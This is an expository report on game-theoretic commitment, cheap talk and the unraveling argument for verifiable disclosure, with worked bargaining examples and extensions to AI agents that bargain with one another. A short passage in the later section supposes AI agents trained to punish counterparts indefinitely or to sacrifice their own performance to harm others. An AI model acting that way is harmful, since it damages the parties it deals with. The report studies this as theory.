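# When commitments can be proven, what does an unproven claim of commitment reveal?

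## Binding oneself, claiming to be bound, and proving it

In bargaining theory, an agent makes a commitment by removing or penalising some of its own later options, so that it will carry out a stated course of action even when it would otherwise prefer not to. A buyer can commit by staking money on never paying above a certain price. In a game of chicken, where two cars head for each other and the first driver to swerve loses, a driver can commit by visibly throwing out the steering wheel. Agents can bind themselves to demands, threats or promises, in each case to change what somebody else does.

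The idea of binding oneself to gain an advantage in bargaining comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he hit on it in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, not the book itself. It now comes up in discussions of AI systems that might bargain with one another. The essay *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that credible commitments can stabilise mutually beneficial agreements, but can also make threats more efficient. In both cases, the binding helps only if the other side believes in it, so agents that haven't bound themselves have a reason to claim that they have. How a listener should interpret such a claim depends a good deal on whether an agent that was truly bound could have proved it.

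### Why giving up options can help

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, the seller would accept much less, and each knows this about the other. Any price in between is better for both than no sale, so whatever price is on the table, at least one of them would give way rather than lose the deal, and the other knows it. Schelling (1956) observed in *An Essay on Bargaining* that the logic of such a situation doesn't lead to any particular price, so tactics decide the outcome.

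The buyer wants the seller to believe that $16,000 is the limit. Saying so achieves little, since the seller knows the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer. Schelling's answer is for the buyer to make the statement true through an enforceable bet with a third party, in which the buyer forfeits $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, so the buyer would refuse it, leaving the seller to choose between $16,000 and no sale.

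The size of the forfeit matters. If it were only $3,000, the buyer would still gain by buying at any price below $17,000, and a seller who worked this out would hold out for nearly that much. The third party is also a weak point, because they collect nothing if the buyer sticks to $16,000. The seller can therefore offer them a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. Schelling concluded that contracts of this kind often bind less than they seem to, unless the third party is hard to reach.

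A bet is only one way to commit. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published 1960) counts any manoeuvre that removes the option of backing down as commitment, such as driving too fast to stop. He also counts handing the decision to someone with a motive to follow through, and making one's own retreat so painful that even an outcome that harms both sides looks better. In game-theoretic terms, each of these roughly amounts to a player visibly and irreversibly reducing some of its own payoffs, the numbers that represent how good each outcome is for it.

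One of the book's small games shows how that can help. Column first picks left or right. Row sees the choice and then picks top or bottom. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column picks left | Column picks right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row picks top | 2, 5 | 1, 0 |
| Row picks bottom | 0, 1 | 5, 2 |

Without a penalty, Row plays top if Column plays left (2 beats 0) and bottom if Column plays right (5 beats 1). Column can work this out, so it picks left, which gives it 5 rather than 2, and Row gets 2. If, before Column moves, Row attaches a penalty of 5 to playing top, Row's payoffs in the top row drop to −3 and −4, and Row will play bottom whatever Column does. Column now gets 1 from left and 2 from right, so it picks right. Row never pays the penalty, and its payoff rises from 2 to 5, even though the penalty made two of its possible outcomes worse and none better.

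This depends on Column knowing about the penalty. Schelling does not work out what happens if the penalty is secret, but the result follows from his numbers. Column, unaware of the penalty, picks left and expects Row to play top. The penalty makes top worse for Row than bottom, so Row plays bottom and gets 0, which is less than Row would have got without the commitment. Schelling's essay describes commitment as a "needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other side can see and understand it. It also shows how this can go wrong by accident, with an example in which two people bargain by post and each signs a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives. Both are then bound to incompatible prices, and no sale is possible.

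A bargainer that has actually bound itself wants the other side to find out, whereas a player in a game of pure conflict usually tries to hide its strategy.

### Three different things

In the house example, the buyer is bound if the bet exists. The buyer claims to be bound when they tell the seller that it exists, and proves it by showing the seller the recorded and certified contract. A buyer can be bound without claiming to be, and can claim to be bound without proving it or without being bound.

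The claimant is the agent that says it is bound, and the counterpart is the agent that must decide whether to concede or resist. Economists call a bare claim cheap talk. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines this as messages that are costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. A proof is a message that an agent can send only if it is true of that agent, so a message that an unbound agent can forge is not a proof, however official it looks.

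Schelling was clear that words cannot substitute for evidence. In his examples, one can send a signed cheque by post but cannot show over the telephone that a cheque carries a genuine signature, and a man can show that he has a loaded gun but cannot prove it just by saying so. Whether an agent can prove something often depends more on the arrangements around it than on the agent itself. Schelling's best example is the secret ballot. A voter can do what a briber or a thug demands but has no way of showing it, so it makes little sense to pay for the vote or threaten the voter.

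He also imagined a society in which some people belong to a cult whose members treat the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If everyone knows who belongs, the members have the advantage. A member who says "$16,000, cross my heart" has made a final offer, while an outsider who names a price is only bargaining. If people don't know who belongs, an outsider can say "cross my heart" as easily as a member, and the counterpart has to guess whether the speaker is bound.

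### Type, belief and equilibrium

Game theorists developed most of the vocabulary for reasoning about such guesses after Schelling wrote. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, argues that Schelling's examples showed what the theory still lacked. Later tools included John Harsanyi's games of incomplete information, in which players do not know everything that matters about one another.

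A player's type is what it knows about itself and the others do not. Here the type that matters is whether the claimant is bound. *Signaling Games*, a survey by Sobel (2007), uses the term "behavioral type" for a player constrained to follow a given strategy. A bound claimant is a behavioral type because it has no decision left to make. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* sets the problem up differently. The players try to commit before the talks begin, and it is uncertain whether they will later be committed or free to compromise.

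The counterpart's belief is the probability it assigns to the claimant being bound. Before any message arrives, this is the share of bound agents among the claimants it might meet, which game theorists call the prior. A message should change the belief only to the extent that one type is more likely than the other to send it. A message that only bound agents send proves that the sender is bound, while one that both types send equally often should leave the belief unchanged.

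A Nash equilibrium is a prediction of what every player will do, in which no player could do better by acting differently while the others act as predicted. Myerson explains that the idea is appealing because if everyone believed any other prediction, somebody would have a reason to act differently. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same message, so the counterpart learns nothing from it. In a separating equilibrium, each type sends a different message, so the message reveals the type.

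### Dividing ten units

The following example is original to this report. Two agents have 10 units to divide, and one claims to be bound to take 8 or nothing. If the counterpart concedes, the claimant gets 8 and the counterpart gets 2. If the counterpart resists, an unbound claimant backs down and they get 5 each, but a bound claimant cannot back down, so both get nothing.

| | Claimant is bound | Claimant is unbound |
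| --- | --- | --- |
| Counterpart concedes | 8, 2 | 8, 2 |
| Counterpart resists | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

(The claimant's payoff comes first.)

Write b for the counterpart's belief that the claimant is bound. Conceding gives the counterpart 2 for certain. Resisting gives it 5 with probability 1 − b and nothing otherwise, which is worth 5(1 − b) on average. So it concedes when

2 ≥ 5(1 − b), that is, when b ≥ 0.6.

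At exactly 0.6 the two choices are worth the same, and we can assume that the counterpart concedes. The threshold rises with the size of the claimant's demand. For a demand of d units, between 5 and 10, the same calculation gives a threshold of (d − 5)/5. A claimant asking for 6 needs the counterpart to put the probability that it is bound at 0.2 or more, while one asking for 9 needs 0.8 or more.

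Whether the claimant can raise the belief to 0.6 by talking depends on whether the claimant has a reason to lie. Farrell and Rabin describe a firm, Rayco, that is choosing between a demanding job and an undemanding one for a new employee, Sally. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and Rayco can believe her. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she will say her ability is high even when it is low, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim. Farrell and Rabin's test for a believable message is that the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true.

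The claim to be bound fails that test. A bound claimant wants the counterpart to concede because it otherwise gets 0. An unbound claimant also wants a concession, because it would then get 8 instead of 5, and it still gets 5 if the bluff fails. Sobel shows more generally that when all types rank the listener's possible responses in the same order, and nobody is indifferent between them, cheap talk cannot bring about more than one response in equilibrium.

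We assume that every claimant says it is bound. Bound and unbound agents are then equally likely to send this message, so the counterpart's belief that a claimant is bound stays at p, the share of bound agents in the population. We treat p as fixed for now.

With p = 0.3, the counterpart expects 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 from resisting and 2 from conceding, so it resists every claimant. Unbound claimants then back down and get 5. Bound claimants told the truth and can't back down, so 30% of encounters end in conflict, with all 10 units lost. The counterpart would have conceded to them if it had known they were bound.

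With p = 0.7, resisting is worth only 1.5 units, so the counterpart concedes to everyone, including bluffers. This avoids conflict, but in three encounters out of ten the counterpart gives 8 units to an agent that would have settled for 5.

Some unbound agents may not lie, since Farrell and Rabin say that real people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. But at p = 0.3, the counterpart's belief that a claimant is bound reaches 0.6 only if no more than two in seven unbound agents make the claim, since 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 2/7) = 0.6. If the other five kept quiet, the counterpart would start conceding to anyone who made the claim, and each of those five would get 5 units instead of the 8 they could get by claiming. If they care only about units, they will soon start making the claim too.

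The next table compares these outcomes with what would happen if the counterpart could see whether each claimant was bound. The counterpart would then concede to bound claimants and resist unbound ones.

| Share bound (p) | What the counterpart knows | Bound claimant gets | Unbound claimant gets | Counterpart gets, on average | Encounters ending in conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
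| 0.3 | only p | 0 | 5 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 0.3 | each claimant's type | 8 | 5 | 4.1 | none |
| 0.7 | only p | 8 | 8 | 2 | none |
| 0.7 | each claimant's type | 8 | 5 | 2.9 | none |

In both cases, the counterpart is better off knowing whether a claimant is bound. Whether a bound claimant also benefits depends on p. It gains 8 units from being recognised when bound agents are scarce, but it gets those 8 units anyway when they are common. Among claimants, only the bluffers' payoffs then change, and each bluffer loses 3 units.

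Suppose bound agents can prove that they are bound, for example by opening their code to inspection or by locking up money that they forfeit if they back down. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that when sellers can prove the quality of their goods, buyers treat silence as a sign of poor quality. An agent that claims to be bound but offers only its word is silent in this sense. If a bound agent could have sent proof and this one sent none, how far below p should the counterpart's belief fall?

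## How the unraveling argument works and what it assumes

If the 1981 argument about sellers carries over to commitments, the counterpart's belief that an agent without proof is bound should fall to zero. The argument does carry over when bound agents are scarce, but when they are common, the counterpart may learn nothing from a missing proof.

### Two proofs from 1981

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a monopolist with a poor product could keep quiet and let buyers assume the product was average. Competition would make this hard, because better sellers would show their quality and buyers would infer that the silent sellers' products were worse. A monopolist has no such rivals. Grossman also assumed that the monopolist would never meet the same buyer again, which gives it the strongest reason to mislead.

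The seller in the model can be as vague as it likes but cannot lie. If its diamond weighs one ounce, it may say that the diamond weighs at least half an ounce, or say nothing, but it may not claim two ounces. Suppose the seller instead has a closed box that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. A buyer who reads "at least six" on the label can conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer can conclude that a box with no label is empty.

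A seller can always state its exact quality and collect the price that an informed buyer would pay, so it never accepts less. If sellers of two different qualities made the same statement, the buyer couldn't tell them apart and would pay something between the two values. The better seller would then get less than it could by stating its exact quality. Sellers of different qualities therefore make different statements, and each gets the price for its true quality.

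The part of Grossman's argument most useful for claims of commitment concerns statements that nobody backs up. Where checking is free, an honest seller loses nothing by guaranteeing its statement. Buyers therefore assume that a seller who offers no guarantee is lying, and treat the statement as if the seller had said nothing. By that reasoning, a listener learns no more from an unproven claim of commitment than from silence.

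Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modeled the argument as a game. A salesman on commission has several pieces of data about a product and can show or hide each one, but cannot falsify any. The buyer can then buy any quantity, including a fraction of a unit. Milgrom proved that in every sequential equilibrium, the salesman reveals everything that matters to the buyer. A sequential equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which each player also acts in their own interest after messages they did not expect.

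Without that condition, the game has another equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores all reports and the salesman therefore reports nothing useful. Milgrom thought this unnatural, since a buyer who has precise information would be unlikely to ignore it. He also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's data. In one equilibrium of that game, the salesman shows the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown.

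### From the average to the worst

This example applies the same reasoning to numbers made up for this report. A product has a quality of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, each equally likely, and the buyer pays a price equal to the quality it expects. Every seller can prove its quality for free or stay silent.

If all sellers stay silent, the buyer pays 3. Sellers of quality 4 and 5 can get more by proving their quality, so they do. The buyer now knows that a silent seller has quality 1, 2 or 3 and pays only 2, so the seller of quality 3 has a reason to prove its quality too.

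| Qualities still silent | What the buyer pays for silence | Who gains by giving proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | nobody |

Buyers and sellers can work through these rounds in their heads before the first sale. The worst seller gets 1 whether or not it gives proof, so it may as well stay silent.

Milgrom's proof reaches the same result without the rounds. Each seller can get paid its own quality by proving it, so the five payments must be at least 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which average 3. The actual payments must average exactly 3, because the buyer's estimates have to be right on average. No seller can therefore be paid more than its own quality. As a group, the sellers earn no more than they did when everyone was silent, but the two best sellers gain 3 between them and the two worst lose 3.

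The buyer's conclusion about silent sellers is a sceptical belief, meaning a belief that an agent that could have given a proof and did not is of the worst type. Milgrom called this attitude "extreme skepticism". Here the belief is correct, because a seller of quality 1 is the only one with nothing to gain from proof.

The buyer's belief that a silent seller has the worst quality is harder to justify if even the worst seller proves its quality. Buyers then never meet a silent seller, and their prior beliefs about quality alone don't settle what silence would mean. In Grossman's argument, the buyer works out which seller could have profited by saying nothing. He stressed that this requires no experience with the seller, only an understanding of its motives, so in principle it works between agents that meet once.

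Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) point out in *From Design to Disclosure* that scepticism alone makes full disclosure an equilibrium, but not necessarily the only one. A sender that expects the receiver to assume the worst has no reason to hide anything. Ruling out other equilibria requires a stronger condition, that in any group of types sending the same message, at least one would strictly gain by breaking away. The five qualities meet this condition at every step, but bound and unbound agents don't always meet it.

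### Free proofs in the ten-unit example

In the earlier example, the claimant demands 8 of 10 units, and the counterpart concedes only if it thinks the probability that the claimant is bound is at least 0.6. Now suppose every bound claimant can prove for free that it is bound, and no unbound claimant can produce such a proof. The consequences are worked out here, not taken from a published source.

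When p = 0.3 and nobody offers proof, the counterpart resists everyone and bound claimants get nothing. A bound claimant that proves its commitment gets 8, because the counterpart would rather have 2 than 0. So all bound claimants offer proof, and the counterpart can infer that anyone without proof is unbound. It resists the unbound claimants, who back down and get 5. With only two types, the unraveling takes a single step.

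Conflict disappears, just as it would if the counterpart could see each claimant's type. Unbound claimants get what they got before, so at this value of p allowing proof leaves nobody worse off.

This equilibrium is the only one at p = 0.3. Bound claimants would stay silent only if the counterpart conceded to silent claimants, and it concedes only if at least 60% of silent claimants are bound. Even if every bound claimant stayed silent, only 30% of silent claimants would be bound.

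At p = 0.7, the separating pattern is still an equilibrium. Bound claimants give proof and get 8, while bluffers get 5 and so lose 3 units each.

But the pooling equilibrium, in which nobody gives proof and the counterpart concedes to everyone, also remains. A bound claimant gets 8 in it with or without proof, so it gains nothing by giving proof. As long as bound claimants don't give proof, a missing proof carries no information, and the counterpart is right to keep its belief at 0.7.

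Some bound claimants could even give proof out of habit without changing this. If 5 in every 14 did so, the remaining 9 would make up 0.7 × 9/14 = 0.45 of all claimants. Adding the 0.3 who are unbound gives a silent group of 0.75, of which exactly 60% are bound, so the counterpart would still concede.

When bound agents are scarce, a counterpart who hears an unproven claim of commitment should conclude that the claimant is not bound. When bound agents are common, the counterpart could conclude the same or keep its earlier belief, depending on what bound agents usually do.

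### Why an all-or-nothing response matters

In Grossman's model the buyer pays a price, and in Milgrom's the buyer chooses a quantity. Either can rise a little whenever the news gets a little better. The counterpart in the ten-unit example can only concede or resist. Once its belief that the claimant is bound reaches 0.6, better news doesn't change its choice, so a bound claimant gains nothing by proving its commitment.

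*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) gives a general test for cases in which the receiver chooses from a finite list of actions. A pattern of play in which each type of sender gets a non-random response is an equilibrium outcome if two conditions hold. The first is that every type does at least as well as it would by revealing everything, and the second is that the receiver's responses are in its own interest, given what it learns from the pattern.

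Conceding to everyone passes this test at p = 0.7. Bound claimants get 8 either way, unbound ones get 8 where the truth would get them 5, and the counterpart prefers 2 to the 1.5 it expects from resisting. At p = 0.3 it fails, because the counterpart would do better to resist. (In Titova and Zhang's model the sender's payoff depends only on what the receiver does, which isn't quite true here, but the direct calculation above gives the same answer.)

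Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) show in *Withholding Verifiable Information* how much a seller can hide in this way. In one version of their example, a seller profits only by selling a product together with an add-on. Quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the buyer takes the bundle only if she expects a quality of at least 3/4. If every seller revealed its quality, only the top quarter would sell the bundle. If all sellers in the upper half instead state only that their quality is at least 1/2, the average among them is 3/4, so the buyer takes the bundle from all of them and sales are twice as frequent. The best sellers could prove more, but they would gain nothing because they already make the sale. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium of this game.

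A concession that grows with belief restores the argument. A claimant bound to take 8 or nothing can't accept part of a concession, so the gradation has to come from somewhere else. Differences among counterparts would supply it. Suppose, in another extension original to this report, that conceding is not worth 2 to every counterpart. Some lose face by giving in and others are glad to have the matter settled, so the value of conceding is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5, and the claimant can't see it. A counterpart that values conceding at c will concede if

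c ≥ 5(1 − b),

and the share of counterparts for which this holds is exactly b.

At p = 0.7, a bound claimant without proof gets its 8 units 70% of the time, or 5.6 on average, while one with proof gets 8. Every bound claimant therefore gives proof, so any claimant that stays silent must be unbound. This holds for any p below 1, because silent claimants get fewer concessions than those with proof whenever some of the silent ones are unbound.

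Much less variety among counterparts would also be enough. If one counterpart in a hundred resists claimants that show no proof, a bound claimant gets 7.92 on average by withholding proof and 8 by giving it. The pooling equilibrium at p = 0.7 is therefore rather fragile, since free proof can never hurt a bound claimant in this example and the slightest doubt about the counterpart makes it worth giving. But the equilibrium would survive if giving proof lowered the claimant's payoff by a small amount such as 0.1 units, which is more than the 0.08 it would lose on average by withholding proof.

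The counterpart could also try to produce the separating outcome by announcing that it will resist anyone without proof. If bound claimants believe the announcement, they send proof, and resisting the rest is then in the counterpart's interest. If they don't hear it, following through gets the counterpart 1.5 on average instead of 2.

### Earlier work on revealing commitments

Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, applies unraveling to advanced AI systems that might fight one another. The private information is an agent's ability or willingness to fight. The strongest agents reveal their strength so that weaker ones give in without a fight, which leaves the next strongest with nothing to gain from hiding theirs, and so on. In a footnote, Clifton lists "commitment credibility" alongside combat strength and resolve as something strong agents would reveal. This comes close to the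 case of an agent that has bound itself, but Clifton doesn't develop it.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) discusses unraveling among computer agents that can condition their behaviour on one another's source code. The private information in its main example is again military, and consists of the strength of a country's army and the location of its weak point. This report's original steps are to treat the fact of being bound as the thing to prove, and to ask what an unproven claim of being bound reveals at different values of p.

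One of Schelling's ways to commit was to hand the decision to someone with a motive to follow through. A firm's owner does this by hiring a manager whose pay rewards aggressive competition. Hughes and Williams (2008), in *Commitments and disclosure in oligopolies*, studied this sort of commitment and its disclosure. They counted as a commitment any device that gives a firm a strategic incentive to alter its production, including forward contracts, research spending and terms of pay.

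*Decisions of duopoly firms on sharing information on their delegation contracts* (Baik and Lee, 2020) examines whether owners choose to reveal their managers' contracts. Kopel and Putz (2020), in *Disclosure of Managerial Contract Information in a Vertically Related Market*, report that Baik and Lee found both owners always do, whether the firms compete on quantity or on price. This is the result one would expect from the unraveling argument.

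Kang (2024), in *Endogenous Information Disclosure in Contests with Delegation*, found a different result when two players compete for a prize. When the prize is worth about the same to both, one player discloses its delegation contract and the other doesn't. When they value it too differently, only the player that values it less discloses. Both players have a contract, so a player's silence doesn't mean it has nothing to disclose. Kang's players, like Baik and Lee's firms, decide whether to reveal the details of a contract, whereas the counterpart in the ten-unit example doesn't know whether any commitment exists.

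Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, reaches a sceptical conclusion in a model without proofs. A borrower offers a lender an interest rate, and if she fails to repay, a court gives her assets to the lender. Her promise is more credible the more she has to lose, but the lender can't see what she owns and has to judge her by the rate she offers. By Li's formulas, a borrower known to have assets of 0.24 can credibly offer 20% and earns 0.16, while one known to have 0.75 can offer 50% and earns 0.25. If the assets are hidden and these are the only two types, both earn 0.16.

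A borrower therefore gains nothing from commitment power that the lender can't see, even though she had no way to prove it and so did not choose to withhold anything. This result relies on the Intuitive Criterion, which limits what the lender may believe after an unexpected offer. The result also concerns promises to pay, and does not carry over directly to demands. In the ten-unit example without proofs, the counterpart treats every claimant as bound when p = 0.7.

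### What has to be true

For a missing proof to identify an unbound agent, the argument needs six assumptions.

1. Every bound agent has a proof, and this is common knowledge: both sides know it, know that the other knows it, and so on. Milgrom noted that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." If some bound agents have nothing to show, a silent agent may be one of them.

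2. Proof is free. Grossman himself warned that his result fails when disclosure is costly.

3. An unbound agent cannot forge a proof. Grossman's buyers can check a claim after the sale, because they can return a diamond that turns out to be too light. A counterpart that tests a commitment by resisting ends up with nothing if the claim is true. It needs evidence beforehand, or else a reliable audit afterwards and an enforceable promise that a claimant exposed as unbound will return the extra 3 units.

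4. Every bound agent gains from being identified. In one of Ali and colleagues' examples, a buyer who proves to a monopolist how much she values a product gains nothing, because the monopolist then charges her the full amount. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a country with a strong army that refuses inspection because the inspectors would also find its weak point.

5. The counterpart looks at proofs and draws the right conclusion when there is none. Milgrom's choice of equilibrium obliges the buyer to take every report into account, but nothing obliges a counterpart in a real negotiation to read what it receives.

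6. The share of bound agents is fixed. In the 1981 models, the seller's quality is settled before the seller decides what to disclose.

The last assumption fits products much better than commitments. In the second half of his paper, Grossman considers sellers who cannot prove their product's quality but can promise compensation if it breaks down. Sellers of every quality then offer the same full warranty, because buyers suspect anyone who offers less. The warranty does not change the product's quality. But an unbound claimant can become bound by signing an enforceable promise to pay the counterpart more than 5 units if it backs down, since backing down would then be worse for it than conflict. With free proofs and a sceptical counterpart, signing would raise the claimant's payoff from 5 to 8.

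## Who chooses to bind, and whether the counterpart looks

Claimants can often choose whether to bind themselves, so the share of bound agents, p, depends on whether proof is possible, what it costs and whether anybody looks at it. The calculations below that use the ten-unit example are original.

### Binding that nobody can see

Suppose a claimant can bind itself but has no way to show it. The counterpart responds the same way whether or not the claimant is bound. If the counterpart concedes, the claimant gets 8 either way. If the counterpart resists, a bound claimant gets 0 and an unbound one gets 5. Binding never helps, and it hurts if there is any chance of resistance, so the claimant has no strategic reason to bind itself.

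This makes the unproven claim empty for a second reason, since there are no bound agents to make it truthfully. The counterpart resists everyone, and both sides get 5.

(Strictly speaking, another equilibrium exists if binding is free. If claimants bind at least 60% of the time, the counterpart does best to concede, and a claimant that is sure of a concession loses nothing by binding. But it gains nothing either, so a binding cost of 0.01 units would end this pattern, and so would one counterpart in a thousand that resists.)

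Some agents are bound for reasons unrelated to winning a negotiation. The law may forbid an agent to settle below some figure, or its training or values may make it unwilling to. Clifton describes agents so unforgiving that they would rather punish a counterpart indefinitely than accept any settlement but the one they prefer. They behave as if committed, although they never chose to be. Training could encourage such behaviour, because developers who select the agents that do best relative to their opponents may, Clifton notes, favour agents that sacrifice some of their own performance to harm others.

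The share of such agents, x, doesn't depend on the incentives in the negotiation, so if nobody can prove anything, p falls to x.

A developer might also train an agent to hold out because holding out wins concessions. The developer is then a principal, a party that has someone else act for it, and its instructions are a commitment that outsiders may not be able to see. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) found that unobservable contracts between principals and their agents can't work as commitments, as far as Nash equilibrium outcomes go, if two things are common knowledge: that some contract solves the usual problems of getting an agent to do its job, and that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz also found that this result can change when these conditions fail.

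Kockesen and Ok (2004), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, studied games in which only one side can delegate, and found that it may do so for purely strategic reasons even if the contract is completely hidden. The equilibrium with free binding suggests how a hidden commitment could matter, since the counterpart there concedes because it expects a commitment, even though it doesn't see one. But a claimant can't create that expectation by binding itself in secret, so a hidden commitment is of little use when the counterpart expects a bluff.

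### Binding that can be proven

A claimant can now bind itself and prove it, and doing both lowers its payoff by k units. It gets 8 − k if it does both and 5 if it stays unbound, so it does better by binding whenever k is less than 3.

This changes who benefits from proof. With p fixed at 0.3, free proof left nobody worse off. But if every claimant can bind itself and prove it for less than 3 units, every claimant will, and the counterpart will get 2 each time. The counterpart would get 5 if proof were impossible and x were zero, so it would prefer that claimants couldn't prove their commitments, even though it now knows the truth about every claimant.

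The inference from a missing proof, however, gets stronger. Suppose the cost k differs between claimants. Those with k below 3 bind and prove it, so they have no need to bluff, while those with k above 3 do neither. A claimant that offers only its word therefore probably did not bind, because its cost was too high.

### When both sides can bind

So far only one side could bind itself. Suppose instead that each of two agents can provably bind itself to take 8 or nothing, which reduces its payoff by k. Each decides whether to bind itself without seeing the other's choice, and an unbound agent then concedes to a bound one.

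| | Other agent binds | Other agent stays unbound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent binds | −k, −k | 8 − k, 2 |
| Agent stays unbound | 2, 8 − k | 5, 5 |

If the other agent binds with probability q, binding is worth 8(1 − q) − k on average and staying unbound is worth 2q + 5(1 − q). In the symmetric equilibrium, these must be equal, which gives

q = (3 − k)/5.

Conflict occurs when both bind, which has probability q².

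| Cost of binding and proving (k) | Probability that each agent binds | Encounters ending in conflict | Each agent's average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 36% | 3.2 |
| 1 | 40% | 16% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 20% | 4% | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0% | none | 5 |

Making commitments easier to prove therefore leads to more conflict here, and both agents would be better off if proof took too much effort to be worth using. Nobody has to be fooled for this to happen. Every proof is genuine, every agent without one is unbound, and each side believes this about the other. Proof prevents the conflicts that come from mistaking a bound agent for a bluffer, but it can't stop two agents from binding themselves to incompatible demands, as Schelling's two bargainers did when their letters crossed in the post.

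The game also has two equilibria without conflict, in which one agent binds and the other doesn't. To reach one of them, the agents need some means of determining which of them gives way. The rate of conflict also depends on the size of the demand. For a demand of d units, the formula becomes q = (d − 5 − k)/5, so with k = 0, conflict would occur in 4% of encounters if the only possible demand were 6, and in 64% if it were 9.

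Clifton argues that advanced AI systems, however good they are at making commitments credible and disclosing information, will sometimes have to commit while still uncertain about what others have committed to. A greater ability to commit could also make incompatible commitments more likely. DiGiovanni models this problem in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026). Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, might be bargaining over a legal settlement or a share of computing power. Before they start, each can commit to constraints on how it will bargain. The bargaining ends in either compatible demands or a clash, for example if Alice has locked in a demand for 50% and Bob has locked in one for 70%.

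Unlike DiGiovanni's model, the 36% figure assumes that the agents reach an equilibrium, because it requires each agent to know how likely the other is to bind. In the follow-up essay *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni argues that AI bargainers often won't know this, since they could choose from a wide range of conditional commitments, and a record of smaller disputes may be a poor guide to a larger one.

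Wrong guesses about whether the other agent will bind make a large difference in the ten-unit example. Suppose k = 0 and each agent thinks the other has a 30% chance of binding. Each then expects 5.6 from binding and 4.1 from staying unbound, so both bind and conflict is certain. If each thinks the chance is 70%, each expects 2.4 from binding and 2.9 from staying unbound, so neither binds.

Clifton suggests that agents could commit in layers, moving to a second bargaining process if their first commitments turn out to be incompatible, and so on. DiGiovanni objects that, in the simplest version, Alice has a reason to demand more if Bob will lower his demands whenever they clash with hers. According to DiGiovanni, "renegotiation programs" avoid this problem because a counterpart that raises its demands in response no longer qualifies for the renegotiation.

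### When the counterpart's view is slightly wrong

A counterpart may also see a commitment imperfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in observing the first mover's choice eliminates the advantage of moving first. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, use these payoffs for two competing firms, with the leader's payoff first:

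| | Follower produces little | Follower produces a moderate amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader produces a lot | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Leader produces a moderate amount | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice, the leader produces a lot, the follower produces little, and the leader gets a payoff of 2. If the follower doesn't see it, the leader does better by producing a moderate amount, whatever the follower does, and both get 1. The leader therefore gains 1 by being seen to commit.

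If the follower misreads the leader's choice 1% of the time, the leader can't always produce a lot in equilibrium. The follower would know that this was the leader's strategy, so it would dismiss any sign of moderate output as an error and still produce little. The leader could then switch to moderate output and get 3. In the only equilibrium where neither firm randomises, both produce a moderate amount, and the follower dismisses any sign of high output as an error.

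Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this conclusion depends on ruling out randomised strategies. If the noise is small, the game always has a mixed equilibrium, in which players randomise, that is close to the outcome with perfect observation. By Oechssler and Schlag's formulas, with 1% noise the leader produces a lot 99% of the time in this equilibrium. A sign of moderate output is then equally likely to be correct or a misreading of high output, so a follower who sees one is willing to randomise and produces little 49% of the time. The leader gets 1.99. In a second mixed equilibrium, the leader produces a lot only 1% of the time and gets about 1.01, losing almost all of the advantage.

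The ten-unit example has three equilibria of the same kind. Suppose that only the claimant can bind, that binding reduces its payoff by 1 unit, and that the counterpart runs a check that is wrong 1% of the time, whether or not the claimant is bound.

| Share of claimants that bind | If the claimant passes the check | If the claimant fails the check | Belief that a claimant that failed is bound | Claimant's average payoff |
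| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | resist | resist | 0 | 5 |
| 1.5% | concede 76% of the time | resist | 0.0002 | 5.02 |
| 99.3% | concede | concede 65% of the time | 0.6 | 6.97 |

With a perfect check, the claimant would get 7. It loses the whole value of commitment in the first equilibrium, where even a claimant that passes gets no concession. It loses almost all of that value in the second and keeps almost all of it in the third. In the third, a failed check is much weaker evidence that the claimant is unbound than the unraveling argument would suggest. Nearly every claimant is bound, so many of the failures are errors, and the counterpart's belief that the claimant is bound falls from 0.993 only to 0.6, the threshold for conceding.

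Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection picks the equilibrium close to the outcome under perfect observation. Oechssler and Schlag instead modelled populations that gradually learn or imitate what works. That equilibrium was the sole long-run outcome in only one of their classes of models. In the others, the equilibrium without commitment could prevail, and in one of these it always did once the population was larger than 1 divided by the error rate, or more than 100 players at 1% noise.

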